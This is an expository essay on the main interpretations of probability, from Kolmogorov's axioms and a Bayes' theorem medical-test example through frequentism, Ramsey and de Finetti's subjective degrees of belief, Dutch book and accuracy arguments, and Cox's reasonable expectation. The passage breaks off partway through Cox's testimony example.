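# Interpretations of Probability: Belief, Plausibility, Reasonable Expectation, Implication and Propensity

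## What are the rules of probability, and what does it mean to interpret them?

Probability theory is the mathematics of chance and uncertainty. It began in the seventeenth century, when Pierre de Fermat and Blaise Pascal exchanged letters about games of chance, and took its standard modern form in 1933, when Andrey Kolmogorov published a short list of axioms. Physicists, insurers and weather forecasters now use the same rules, but people who agree on every calculation still disagree about what the numbers measure.

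An interpretation of probability says what a probability measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), a survey by the philosopher Alan Hájek, distinguishes a looser and a stricter use of the word "interpretation". In the looser use, an interpretation explains what makes a remark like "there's a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" true. In the stricter use, it gives a meaning to the symbol P in the mathematical theory, so that the axioms become true statements about some subject. The five interpretations in this report take probability to measure a person's degree of belief, a reasonable expectation, a plausibility, a degree of implication, or a physical propensity.

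### The rules

Probabilities attach to events or to statements. Kolmogorov's *Foundations of the Theory of Probability* (1950), the English edition of the 1933 work, treats each event as a set of possible outcomes. If a coin is tossed twice, the possible outcomes are HH, HT, TH and TT, and the event "both tosses agree" is the set that contains HH and TT. Philosophers often prefer statements, and write "and", "or" and "not" where Kolmogorov has overlaps, unions and complements of sets, but the arithmetic is the same.

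Leaving aside two axioms about which sets count as events, Kolmogorov's elementary theory has three:

1. No probability is negative: P(A) ≥ 0.
2. A statement that is bound to be true has probability 1.
3. If A and B cannot both be true, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

The third is the sum rule. Since A and not-A cannot both be true, and one of them must be, their probabilities add up to 1. Neither is negative, so both lie between 0 and 1. When A and B can both be true, adding their probabilities counts the overlap twice, so we subtract it once. The probability that a fair die lands odd or below 4 is 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/6 = 4/6, because 1 and 3 are both odd and below 4. Kolmogorov also extends the sum rule to infinite lists of events. This extension is called countable additivity, and some theorists reject it.

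Conditional probability, the probability of one statement given another, is a ratio:

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is greater than 0.

The probability that a die lands 1, given that it lands odd, is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. Multiplying out the ratio, and keeping some background information C in place throughout, gives the product rule:

P(A and B given C) = P(A given C) × P(B given A and C).

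By the product rule, the chance of drawing two aces in a row from a full pack, without putting the first card back, is 4/52 × 3/51 = 1/221. Some authors, including Karl Popper, treat conditional probability as basic and give it its own axioms. The product rule then no longer follows from the definition of conditional probability, so they have to assume it or argue for it.

Bayes' theorem, which carries the name of the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, takes two lines. Write the probability of "A and B" in both possible orders, then divide by P(B):

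P(A|B) × P(B) = P(A and B) = P(B|A) × P(A)

P(A|B) = P(B|A) × P(A) / P(B)

Bayes' theorem lets us get from the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis to the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

### A medical test

Suppose an illness affects 1% of a population. A test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 5% of people who are well. A doctor tests a randomly chosen person, and the result is positive. How probable is it that this person is ill?

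A positive result can come from an ill person or from a well one, so the sum and product rules give

P(positive) = 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.009 + 0.0495 = 0.0585.

Bayes' theorem then gives P(ill | positive) = 0.009/0.0585, or about 15%. Counting people gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 people, 100 are ill and 90 of those test positive, while 9,900 are well and 495 of those test positive, so 90 of the 585 people who test positive are ill. The probability is low because the well outnumber the ill by 99 to 1, so even a 5% false positive rate produces far more false positives than true ones.

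Anyone who accepts the three starting figures has to accept the 15%. What it is 15% *of* depends on the reading.

- For the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, it is how strongly some particular person believes that the patient is ill; if that person is the doctor, 15 cents would seem to the doctor a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the patient is ill.
- For the physicist Richard Cox, it is a reasonable expectation, the degree of assent to "the patient is ill" to which the evidence entitles whoever has it.
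- For the physicist Edwin Jaynes, it is the plausibility of that statement on the stated information, expressed on a numerical scale.
- For the physicists Kevin Knuth and John Skilling, who develop an idea of the economist John Maynard Keynes, it is the degree to which the evidence implies that the patient is ill, where 100% would mean that the illness followed logically.
- For Popper, it would have to be a propensity, a tendency of some physical set-up to produce illness in people who test positive, which is an awkward thing to believe in when the illness came before the test.

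### Why the axioms do not settle the matter

Kolmogorov did not expect the axioms to determine the right interpretation of probability. He wanted to develop probability the way mathematicians develop geometry, by proving theorems from axioms without asking what the points and lines are. He observed that any such theory has an "unlimited number of concrete interpretations", including some in fields unrelated to chance.

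Length obeys the rules of probability. If you cut a metre stick into pieces and measure each piece as a fraction of the whole, no piece has a negative length, the whole stick has length 1, and the lengths of separate pieces add up. Area obeys the rules too, and can reproduce the medical test. If a strip covers 1% of a square, and you shade 90% of the strip and 5% of the rest, about 15% of the shaded area lies in the strip. The calculation is the same as the doctor's, but it involves no beliefs or chance process. Hájek also mentions mass and volume, and remarks that nobody seriously considers these quantities interpretations of probability, because they play the wrong role in our thinking.

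The axioms also leave nearly all the numbers open. Kolmogorov shows that for a finite set of outcomes, any non-negative numbers that add up to 1 satisfy them. A die with probability 1/6 on every face satisfies the axioms, and so does one with probability 1/2 on the six and 1/10 on each other face. In the medical example, the rules lead from 1%, 90% and 5% to 15%, but the doctor must get those first three numbers from somewhere else. Interpretations differ a good deal in how much they help with this. De Finetti, for example, lets each person use their own starting numbers, as long as the whole set obeys the rules.

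### Salmon's tests

If fitting the axioms is not enough, an interpretation needs some further test. The American philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed three criteria in the 1960s, and Hájek also starts from them. *Admissibility* means that the axioms are true when P has the proposed meaning. *Ascertainability* means that there is some method, at least in principle, for finding the probabilities. *Applicability* means that the probabilities are useful, and here Salmon quoted the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler: "Probability is the very guide of life."

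Length and area easily pass the first two tests but fail the third, applicability. Hájek breaks this test into parts. An interpretation should explain why more probable events generally happen more often than less probable ones, why someone who knows that one event is more probable than another ought to be more confident of it, and how probabilities bear on decisions and on science. It should also allow probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Assigning 1 to every true statement and 0 to every false one satisfies all the axioms but leaves no uncertainty to measure.

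According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon*, Salmon judged raw degrees of belief inadmissible. He thought degrees of belief that a betting requirement has brought into line with the rules were admissible and ascertainable, but not applicable, because they are compatible with any inference from what a person has observed to what they have not. He also judged the logical reading, on which probability is a relation between evidence and hypothesis, not applicable, because he could find in it no reason to expect the probable rather than the improbable. He thought the frequency reading came closest to passing all three tests, though he conceded that it had trouble with ascertainability.

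Hájek is less strict about admissibility. There are several rival sets of axioms, so an interpretation is admissible only relative to one of them, and some leading interpretations violate one of Kolmogorov's axioms. He says that if an interpretation broke an axiom but did extremely well on the other two tests, we should embrace it. That seems right, but it makes us rely mostly on applicability, the vaguest of the three tests.

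Hájek also sorts readings by the concept each one tries to capture. The first is evidential support, as in the claim that, given the geological data, California will probably have a major earthquake this decade. The second is a person's confidence, as when someone is not sure that it will rain in Canberra this week but thinks it probably will. The third is physical chance, which exists in the world regardless of what anyone thinks, as when a radium atom will probably decay within 10,000 years. Ramsey and de Finetti are clearly concerned with confidence, Popper with physical chance, and Keynes, Knuth and Skilling with evidential support. Cox and Jaynes are also closest to evidential support, although an expectation has to be held by someone.

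Hájek admits that the three concepts are not sharply separated, since both the evidence and a person's opinions about physical chances ought to affect their confidence. The medical example involves all three. The 5% rate of false alarms looks like a physical fact about the test, the 15% seems to be what the evidence supports, and a sensible doctor's confidence would presumably follow that figure.

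### Frequencies and the single case

Another physical reading, older than Popper's, identifies probability with frequency. It comes first here because defenders of the other readings so often define their views against it. In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), the English logician John Venn rejected the idea that probability concerns how firmly people hold their beliefs. He took what he called the Material view, that logic studies the laws of things, not the laws of our minds in thinking about them. For Venn, probability begins with a series, a large collection of cases that vary individually while the proportions stay fairly steady. Writing about the share of boys among births, he said that "probability is nothing but that proportion".

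This makes the sum rule a matter of counting. If two events never happen together, the number of times that one or the other happens is the sum of their counts, and dividing by the number of trials turns counts into frequencies. In the medical example, the 15% is 90 out of 585. But if probability is the proportion in an actual, finite collection, odd results follow. A coin tossed only once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, however well it was made. A coin tossed an odd number of times cannot be fair. A coin that nobody tosses has no probability of heads, although, as Hájek points out, a coin that nobody measures still has a diameter.

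Richard von Mises, in his 1940 lecture *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, avoided these results by using infinite sequences. He started from the *kollektiv*, an infinite sequence of results in which the relative frequency of each result approaches a limit. That limit must stay the same in any subsequence chosen by a rule based only on earlier results. Betting only after two losses in a row is such a rule, and experience shows that gamblers gain nothing by it. The probability of a result is its limiting frequency within the kollektiv. Kolmogorov drew largely on von Mises when he explained how to apply his own theory to experiments. Von Mises accepted Kolmogorov's axioms as part of his theory, but "in no way as a substitute" for his definition of probability.

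Every actual sequence of results is finite. Von Mises answered that actual lines are finite too, and geometry still works well with infinite ones. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a short piece of a straight line fixes the whole line, whereas a finite run of tosses is compatible with any limit, so no amount of observation strictly determines a probability. The limit also depends on the order of the results. The frequency of even numbers tends to 1/2 when the whole numbers are listed in their usual order, but to 1/4 in Hájek's ordering of 1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4 and so on, where every fourth number is even.

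Von Mises's treatment of single events troubled people most. On his definition, a probability belongs to a sequence, and a single event has a probability only as a member of some sequence. He readily accepted this consequence. He refused to apply the theory to whether Napoleon was a real person or a solar myth, and held that "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to one individual. He compared his restricted use of "probability" to physicists' use of "energy", which they define precisely without trying to cover everything people mean by it in conversation.

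The philosopher C. D. Broad (1937) separated two difficulties that von Mises had run together. Von Mises argued that we cannot say how probable it is that a Mr Smith, who turned 40 in 1937, will reach 41. Smith belongs to many classes, such as English men, English human beings and European human beings, and the survival statistics differ from class to class. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a class the reference class problem. Broad replied that this is a separate issue, because the question would be meaningless on von Mises's definition even if Smith belonged to only one class, since the number would describe that class and not Smith.

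Both problems arise in the medical example. The 15% is the rate of illness among people who test positive, but the doctor wants to know about one patient. If that patient is also sixty and has a persistent cough, they belong to narrower classes with other rates. Salmon, who defended the frequency reading, proposed giving the single case a "weight" taken from the frequency in the broadest homogeneous class it belongs to, one that no relevant fact would split into groups with different rates. His teacher Hans Reichenbach had recommended the narrowest class with reliable statistics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Salmon admitted that people making practical decisions often cannot tell whether their class is homogeneous.

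Refusing to assign probabilities to single cases has more serious consequences than von Mises acknowledged. Hájek notes that his definition makes the "probability of death" as meaningless for a million people as for one, since a million is still finite. The refusal also conflicts with physics, where the law of radioactive decay gives the probability that a particular atom will decay in a given hour, whether or not anyone has counted others like it. *Some Thoughts on Wesley Salmon's Contributions to the Philosophy of Probability* (2022) defends single-case chances on similar grounds, arguing that they do better than frequencies at least where the probability model comes from a theory rather than a tally of results. Popper introduced propensities to supply a physical probability for the single event. Ramsey and de Finetti do not need one because they treat probability as degree of belief, and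 a doctor can be 15% confident about one patient, or a historian nearly certain of a claim about Napoleon.

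## Is the number a person's degree of belief?

People can be more or less sure of a single event, so if probability is degree of belief, it can apply to the doctor's one patient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logician Augustus De Morgan proposed this view in 1847. It still lacked a way to measure belief and a reason why the measurements should obey the rules of probability. Ramsey's *Truth and Probability* (1926) supplied both, and de Finetti, who had not read it, soon did the same. According to Galavotti's *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey and de Finetti*, Ramsey's essay was published only in 1931, after his death, and de Finetti presented his version in lectures in Paris in 1935, which he published in 1937.

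### Belief as a basis of action

Ramsey began with how to measure belief. He argued that it is no use telling someone to believe a statement to degree 2/3 unless we know what sort of belief that would be. He proposed that the degree of a belief is, roughly, the extent to which we are prepared to act on it. He rejected the suggestion that it is the intensity of a feeling of conviction, because our firmest beliefs, the ones we take for granted, often come with hardly any feeling. A belief can have a degree without leading to any action. Arsenic is poisonous even if nobody eats it, because it would kill anyone who did, and a belief likewise has its strength because of what the believer would do if the occasion arose.

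His example is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks that one road is probably right and sets off along it, then sees someone half a mile away across the fields and has to decide whether to walk over and ask. Suppose that arriving at the right place is worth 10 units more to the traveller than arriving at the wrong one, and that the longest detour the traveller would accept is as bad as losing 2 units. Asking removes a risk of 1 − p of losing 10 units, where p is the traveller's degree of belief that the chosen road is right. At the longest acceptable detour, the loss from walking equals the expected gain from asking, so 2 = 10 × (1 − p) and p = 0.8. A more confident traveller would accept only a shorter detour.

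De Finetti defined degree of belief in terms of bets. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, your degree of belief in an event is the one price at which you would equally accept buying or selling a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. The doctor's 15 cents for a one-dollar ticket on the illness is such a price. Using the same price for buying and selling matters because if you name a price above what you think the ticket is worth, you may have to buy at it, and if you name one below, you may have to sell.

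Ramsey thought measuring belief by betting was "fundamentally sound", but not general or exact enough. Some people enjoy gambling and others dislike it, and an extra pound means less to someone who already has many. De Finetti suggested keeping the stakes small, but people may not bother about small stakes, as Ramsey had already noticed. Offering the bet can also change the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who bets heavily on sleeping well tonight and then lies awake. It also mentions a man who bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999 that the world would end, and stood to win a million pounds. His bet is little guide to his degree of belief, because he could not have spent the winnings.

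### From preferences to beliefs

To avoid these problems, Ramsey dropped money and worked from preferences alone. This seems circular, because how much you want a gamble depends on both how much you want the prize and how likely you think you are to win it, so we seem to need one of these before we can find the other. Ramsey got around this by using a statement whose truth or falsity the person does not care about for its own sake, which he called an ethically neutral proposition. For most people, "this coin will land heads" is an example.

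Suppose that the doctor prefers an evening at the opera to an evening of paperwork, and has to choose between two gambles:

- the opera if the coin lands heads, paperwork if it lands tails;
- paperwork if it lands heads, the opera if it lands tails.

If the doctor has no preference between the gambles, heads and tails must seem equally likely to them. Ramsey defined this lack of preference as believing "heads" to degree 1/2.

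We can now use the coin to measure value, with paperwork at 0 and the opera at 1. If the doctor would just as soon have a film for certain as toss the coin for the opera on heads and paperwork on tails, the film's value is halfway between the other two, at 0.5. An outcome halfway between paperwork and the film gets 0.25, and further halvings place other outcomes on the scale. In this example, a short walk gets about 0.15.

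With the scale in place, we can find the doctor's belief in any other statement. If the doctor is indifferent between the walk for certain and a gamble that gives the opera if the patient is ill and paperwork if not, then

degree of belief = (value of walk − value of paperwork) / (value of opera − value of paperwork) = (0.15 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.15.

The choice of 0 and 1 for the end points makes no difference, because any other choice would leave this ratio the same, just as ratios of temperature differences are the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. A decent doctor also cares whether the patient is ill. Ramsey allowed for this by making each option a whole course of the world, so the value of "the opera, with the patient ill" already takes the illness into account.

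Ramsey laid down eight axioms about preferences, some requiring consistency and others requiring enough options to fill the scale. From these he proved that degrees of belief lie between 0 and 1 and obey the sum and product rules. Philosophers call such a result a representation theorem, and the statistician Leonard Savage and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey later proved others. The product rule involves the degree of belief in one statement, p, given another, q. Ramsey defined this by the odds on a conditional bet, a bet on p that stands only if q is true. He remarked that such bets were common in the eighteenth century.

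He did not work out the mathematics in detail, because he thought that would be like calculating a result to seven decimal places when it holds only to two. But he concluded that the rules of probability are rules of consistency, which extend ordinary logic to partial belief. If someone's degrees of belief broke these rules, their choices would depend on how the options were presented. A cunning bettor could then make a book against them, and they would lose whatever happened.

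### The Dutch book

Philosophers now use the name "Dutch book" for a set of bets that guarantees a loss at prices the loser accepts. Suppose a person prices tickets on A and not-A at 0.6 each, where a ticket pays 1 if its statement is true. The person considers both prices fair, so a bettor sells them both tickets for 1.2. Exactly one of A and not-A is true, so the person gets back 1 and loses 0.2. If both prices were 0.4, the bettor would buy the two tickets from the person for 0.8 and collect 1, and the person would again lose 0.2. The person can avoid both kinds of loss only if the prices add up to 1.

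The same reasoning gives the sum rule. If A and B cannot both be true, a ticket on "A or B" pays exactly when one of the two separate tickets pays. Anyone who prices the single ticket differently from the pair can buy the more expensive and sell the cheaper, losing the difference. Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* proves the theorem rule by rule. A negative price means paying someone to take a ticket that can never cost them anything, and a price below 1 on a certain truth means selling a ticket for less than it is sure to pay.

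The product rule needs de Finetti's version of the conditional bet. A ticket on A given B pays 1 if both are true and nothing if B is true and A false. If B is false, the seller refunds the price. Suppose that someone prices B at 0.5 and A given B at 0.4. The product rule requires a price of 0.2 for "A and B", but they put it at 0.3. A bettor then offers them three trades, all at their own prices:

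| What the person does | A and B both true | B true, A false | B false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a ticket on "A and B" for 0.30 | +0.70 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Sells a ticket on A given B for 0.40 | −0.60 | +0.40 | 0 |
| Sells a ticket paying 0.40 if B, for 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

According to the Dutch book theorem, anyone whose betting prices break the rules of probability is open to a sure loss. On its own this is no reason to obey the rules, since people who obey them might be open to sure losses too. Hájek compares it to the observation that if you break some rule you will eventually die, which is also true of people who keep the rule. The argument also needs the converse theorem, that nobody can make a Dutch book against you if your prices obey the rules. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved this independently in 1955. If your prices are treated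 as probabilities, your average gain from each bet at those prices is zero, so your average gain from any set of them is also zero. A set of bets that lost in every case would have a negative average. Prices or credences that are safe from a Dutch book are called coherent.

The theorems show that rational credences obey the rules only if we assume that credences match betting prices and that openness to sure loss is irrational. Hájek points out that someone who needs a dollar for the bus home may reasonably pay odd prices for a chance of it without holding odd beliefs. The argument also assumes that someone who would buy each ticket would buy all of them together. But a person who has paid 0.6 for a ticket on A may see that adding the second ticket guarantees a loss, and decline it. Most of us do not live among cunning bettors, and could turn them away if we did. Hájek reports a sharper objection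 from the philosopher David Christensen. If the Bayesian Thought Police tortured everyone who broke the rules, breaking them would be unwise, but that would not show anything wrong with the beliefs.

Defenders reply that the money only illustrates an inconsistency. Someone who prices a bet on A and a bet on not-A at 0.6 each values the pair at 1.2, but the pair is the same thing as a certain payment of 1. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, agrees with this reading of the argument but objects that the inconsistency lies in what the person values, which leaves unclear what is wrong with what they believe.

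The bus fare problem goes away if the stakes are in units of value instead of money. But we usually define such units with a representation theorem like Ramsey's, and as Hájek notes, that theorem already gives the rules of probability, which makes the Dutch book argument unnecessary.

The representation theorem also leaves a gap, because the same choices can fit different degrees of belief. Suppose your choices fit beliefs of 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails, assuming you multiply the value of each outcome by your belief in it and add up the results. They also fit beliefs of 0.25 and 0.25, assuming you multiply each value by the square root of your belief. No choice you make could distinguish the two descriptions, but in the second your beliefs in heads and tails add up to 0.5 instead of 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several philosophers who ask why we should prefer the description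 that obeys the rules of probability.

Ramsey could reply that the 0.25s are not degrees of belief, because he defined the degree of a belief as the fraction by which a person multiplies values when deciding. This definition is reasonable, like recording lengths and not their squares, but it makes the sum rule partly a matter of how we choose the scale. The theorem does establish that the beliefs of a person with consistent preferences *can* be put on a scale where the rules hold.

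### Accuracy instead of money

Ramsey and de Finetti both tie belief to desire, but the tie may not be necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary Zen monk who has beliefs but no preferences, though it adds that even the monk might prefer truth to falsehood. If so, a concern for truth alone may be a reason to obey the rules of probability.

Joyce adapted a game that de Finetti and Savage had devised to reveal people's beliefs. A player receives a dollar, names a number for each of several statements, and later pays back part of the dollar. The payment depends on the squared difference between each number and the statement's truth value, which is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who believes a statement to degree 0.15 expects to lose least by reporting 0.15. With one statement and the full dollar at stake, their expected loss is $0.1275 if they report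 0.15, $0.15 if they report 0, and $0.25 if they report 0.5. De Finetti often treated such reports as the definition of degree of belief. Joyce compares this to defining temperature as whatever thermometers measure, which leaves us unable to ask whether thermometers track anything important or give matching readings.

Joyce's own argument keeps the score and drops the dollar. The squared difference now measures how far a credence is from the truth, and the believer wants it to be small. Take credences of 0.6 in both A and not-A:

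- if A is true, the score is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52;
- if A is false, the same two terms appear in the other order, and the score is again 0.52.

With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, the score is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. So the person with 0.6 and 0.6 can know, without learning anything about A, that the other pair of credences is closer to the truth. Credences that sum to less than 1 have the same problem. For example, 0.7 and 0.3 are closer to the truth than 0.6 and 0.2 whether A is true or false.

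Geometry explains why this always works. The two credences are the coordinates of a point in a square. The truth is at one of two corners, (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the coherent pairs are the points on the straight line between them. If the point is off the line, the perpendicular from it meets the line at a point called the foot. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the original point to either corner is the squared length of the perpendicular plus the squared distance from the foot to that corner. The foot is therefore closer to both corners than the original point is. In this example the foot is (0.5, 0.5), and 0.52 = 0.02 + 0.50.

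Like the Dutch book argument, the accuracy argument needs a converse. Kelley (2020), in *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets*, describes its proponents as trying to show that another set of credences is more accurate than yours in every case if and only if yours are incoherent.

The argument depends heavily on squaring the differences, though. If we add up plain differences, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 score 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, and 0.5 and 0.5 also score 1, so the coherent pair has no advantage. Joyce therefore lays down six conditions that any reasonable measure of inaccuracy should meet, instead of assuming squared error, and proves the result for every measure that meets them. One condition rules out plain differences: if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them must be strictly less inaccurate than either. Joyce defends this condition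 by arguing that it would be absurd for someone to say that their beliefs became less accurate when they raised their confidence, and then recovered when they raised it again by the same amount. This shows that the halfway point should not be *worse*. With plain differences it is never worse, and in our example it is exactly as good. The defence therefore doesn't show that the halfway point must be strictly better, which is the requirement that excludes plain differences, so a critic who prefers them can still reject the condition.

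Joyce has a better case against another rival, calibration, which compares credences with frequencies of truth. Suppose that two of four statements are true. Someone who gives all four a credence of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated, since half of them are true. Someone who gives the true ones 1 and the false ones 0.1 and 0 is slightly miscalibrated, although each of their credences is closer to the truth. Worse, someone who strongly and rightly suspects which two are true could become perfectly calibrated by ignoring their evidence and giving all four 1/2.

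The early accuracy arguments covered people with opinions on only finitely many statements, whereas de Finetti's Dutch book argument has no such limit. Kelley extended the accuracy result to certain infinite collections, and Nielsen (2022), in *Accuracy and Probabilism in Infinite Domains*, extended it to collections of any size. Squared error is awkward for infinite collections because infinitely many small errors can add up to an infinite score, and infinite scores are hard to compare. Nielsen instead uses measures with certain general properties. For instance, no coherent set of credences may give a rival set a better expected score than its own, and the score of any given coherent set must stay below some ceiling in every possible world. Natural measures with these properties are hard to find. One measure that has them gives every coherent set of credences a score of 0 and every incoherent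 set a score of 1, which assumes the conclusion. Another considers only two of the possible worlds. Nielsen has not fully solved the problem of finding better ones, so for infinite collections the theorem is more secure than the argument built on it.

### Whose beliefs?

The arguments so far concern what credences should be like. Psychologists have found that people's actual credences often break the rules of probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says they do so "in spectacular ways". If a probability were just a person's actual confidence, the rules would not hold for probabilities. Salmon reached the same conclusion about raw degrees of belief.

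The usual reply is that people also make mistakes in logic, and nobody concludes that the laws of logic are false. That is fair, but it makes a probability the credence of an idealised person. Hájek says the standard suits agents who know every logical truth, not human beings. Someone who has not looked up the trillionth digit of pi might sensibly be 10% confident that it is a 7, but the rules allow only 0 or 1, because mathematics settles the matter. Ramsey thought it could be right to half-believe a mathematical statement that nobody had proved or refuted, and concluded that a logic of human opinion must sometimes go against formal logic. His measurements also assumed that people always do what they think will best get them what they want. He admitted that psychologists had already discarded this theory, but compared its usefulness to that of Newtonian mechanics, which physicists still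 use though they know it is false.

The arguments also don't always determine which idealised person to consult. Someone with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A should change them, but (0.5, 0.5) is not the only better pair. Credences of 0.505 and 0.495 score about 0.49 if A is true and 0.51 if it is false, both better than the 0.52 that the original pair scores in either case. The Dutch book argument also allows a move to 0.9 and 0.1.

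### How free are the starting numbers?

The doctor in the medical example started from the 1% of the population who are ill. Suppose a colleague hears the same facts but starts from 50% for this patient. After a positive result on the same test, the colleague's probability of illness is 0.45/0.475, or about 95%, compared with the first doctor's 15%. Both doctors are coherent, since the rules tie each doctor's later numbers to their earlier ones but do not require anyone to start from the population figure.

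Ramsey thought it a merit that a person's original expectations may be "any he likes" as long as they are consistent. He compared them to premises in formal logic, which we use to work out what goes with the premises, not to criticise them. He was glad to be rid of the principle of indifference, which treats alternatives as equally probable when we have no reason to favour any of them. He asked how pure logic could divide the spectrum into equally probable bands. Equal bands of wavelength are not equal bands of frequency, so the principle gives different answers depending on which we use. He thought it meaningless to ask which initial degrees of belief are justified.

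Critics consider the same freedom a serious defect. De Finetti's followers require only coherence and a learning rule called conditioning. Under this rule, when you become certain of some evidence, your new credence in a statement should equal your old credence in it given that evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says these requirements allow states of mind "that we would normally call crazy". For example, you could meet both while being certain that this very sentence rules the universe. Some subjectivists also forbid a credence of 0 in anything possible, which makes it rational to have a credence of 0.999 that the sentence rules the universe but irrational to have a credence of 0. Ordinary beliefs can be consistent and still be false, and the encyclopedia objects that strict subjectivists have no similar standard, beyond consistency, for judging degrees of belief.

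Shared evidence does reduce the disagreement. Let the two doctors repeat the test, and suppose they both accept that it is positive for 90% of ill people and 5% of well people, with each result independent of the others once we know whether the patient is ill. If every test comes back positive, their credences in the illness go like this:

| Positive results | Doctor who starts at 1% | Doctor who starts at 50% |
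|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 95% |
| 2 | 77% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 98% | 99.98% |

Coherence alone does not explain why the doctors agree. Neither started with a probability of 0, which no amount of evidence would have changed, and they already agreed about how reliable the test is. A third doctor could be coherent and still treat positive results as signs of health, becoming more confident with each one that the patient is well.

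Ramsey, too, thought that a reasonable belief must do more than satisfy the rules of probability, which he called a logic of consistency. His account of what makes a belief reasonable concerned habits. Suppose someone habitually infers that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that person's best degree of belief that a given yellow toadstool is unwholesome will generally be the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. A degree of belief can then be judged against facts about the world, but the question of which class to use returns, because toadstools have properties other than their color.

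Later subjectivists have tied credences to the opinions of experts or, as the philosopher David Lewis did, to known physical chances. Objective Bayesians go further and hold that a person's evidence largely fixes what their credences should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a spectrum of positions with no sharp line between subjectivists and objective Bayesians. Jon Williamson, for example, requires credences to fit the evidence and otherwise to spread evenly over the basic possibilities. This revives something like the principle of indifference, which Ramsey was glad to lose. The strictest position holds that the evidence allows exactly one credence in each statement, so two doctors who knew the same things about a patient could not both be rational and disagree.

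## What did Cox mean by reasonable expectation, and do the rules follow from it?

The physicist Richard Cox agreed with Ramsey and de Finetti that a single event can have a probability, but he thought the probability depended on evidence, not on anyone's state of mind. *Probability, Frequency, and Reasonable Expectation* (Cox, 1946) begins with a box that holds two white balls and one black ball. Everyone agrees that a blindfolded person will draw a white ball with probability 2/3. The frequency school defines this probability as the share of white balls in an endless series of such draws. Cox joined the other school, which takes it to measure how reasonable it is to expect a white ball on a single draw. He used "expectation" in its everyday sense, not in the statistical sense of "expected value", which is an average.

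Fifteen years later, in *The Algebra of Probable Inference*, Cox (1961) described a probable inference as one "entitled on the evidence to partial assent". The word "entitled" separates this view from Ramsey's. If a doctor feels 60% sure that the patient is ill but the evidence supports only 15%, the doctor's credence is 0.6, but the reasonable expectation is 0.15.

### Probabilities with nothing to count

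Cox thought the frequency definition was too narrow. He considered the probability that the universe contains more than one system of planets, when nobody in 1946 knew whether it did. There is only one universe to look at, and he thought imagining a large collection of universes was just a mental trick.

Cox then gave a series of four examples. The first is the number of heads in some tosses of a coin, where frequencies work well. The second is the mechanical equivalent of heat, a physical constant that converts units of work into units of heat. It has one true value, so we speak of probability only because our knowledge is incomplete, but we can at least imagine a large collection of measurements of it. The third is the inverse of the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetism. The astronomer Arthur Eddington had argued from theory that the inverse should be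 exactly 137. Anyone who gives his argument some weight should become more confident that the value lies in a range that includes 137, although the argument adds no measurements.

The fourth example comes from pure mathematics. Every whole number is a sum of at most nine cubes, but large numbers seem to need fewer. In a 1920 lecture, the mathematician G. H. Hardy discussed how many are enough for every sufficiently large number. Proofs at the time left 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 as possible answers. In calculations covering the first 40,000 numbers and the 2,000 just below a million, numbers that need eight cubes soon stopped appearing, followed by those that need seven. Only two of the 2,000 numbers near a million needed six. Hardy concluded that the answer was almost certainly not 8 or 7, and probably not 6. His reasoning was sensible, but the answer is a single fixed number, so it has no frequency.

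The gambler, the physicist and the mathematician all expect two uncertain things to be less probable together than either is alone. They also think a hypothesis about the origin of life is weaker if it needs two unlikely events than if either event would be enough. The frequency theory explains these habits by counting cases, so it cannot explain why we should keep them when there are no cases to count. This seems to me Cox's best argument. It shows that the rules of probability need some other justification if they apply to Hardy's problem, though it does not refute the frequency definition.

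Venn, who held the frequency view, had doubted that the same laws governed all uncertain belief. He listed several sources of such belief, including other people's testimony, our own memory, conflicting arguments and long deductions. If their laws differed, he thought it futile to try to force them into one science. Cox set out to show that they shared the same laws.

Cox owed much to Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* and said that nothing he read later had impressed him more. But he complained that Keynes had assumed too much by taking the rules themselves as axioms. The rules were so complicated that Cox could not see how anyone would have thought of them without dice, coins or coloured balls in mind. It was as if Euclid had listed Pythagoras's theorem among the axioms of geometry. Cox wanted starting points that "appeal rather immediately to common sense".

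### Two axioms

Cox's first axiom is that, on given evidence, the probability of a statement determines the probability of its denial. The two are connected because any argument that makes a statement more probable makes its denial less probable.

The second concerns "and". Cox noticed that the more entries a bank statement has, the more likely its final total is to be wrong, since one mistake anywhere throws it out. Similarly, a run of luck at cards becomes less likely the longer it has to last. Testimony works in the same way. The medieval travel writer Sir John Maundeville reported that on a clear day you could still see Noah's Ark on top of Mount Ararat. To believe this on his word, we have to accept three things:

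- A: he was writing from recollection, not making things up;
- B: his memory was sound;
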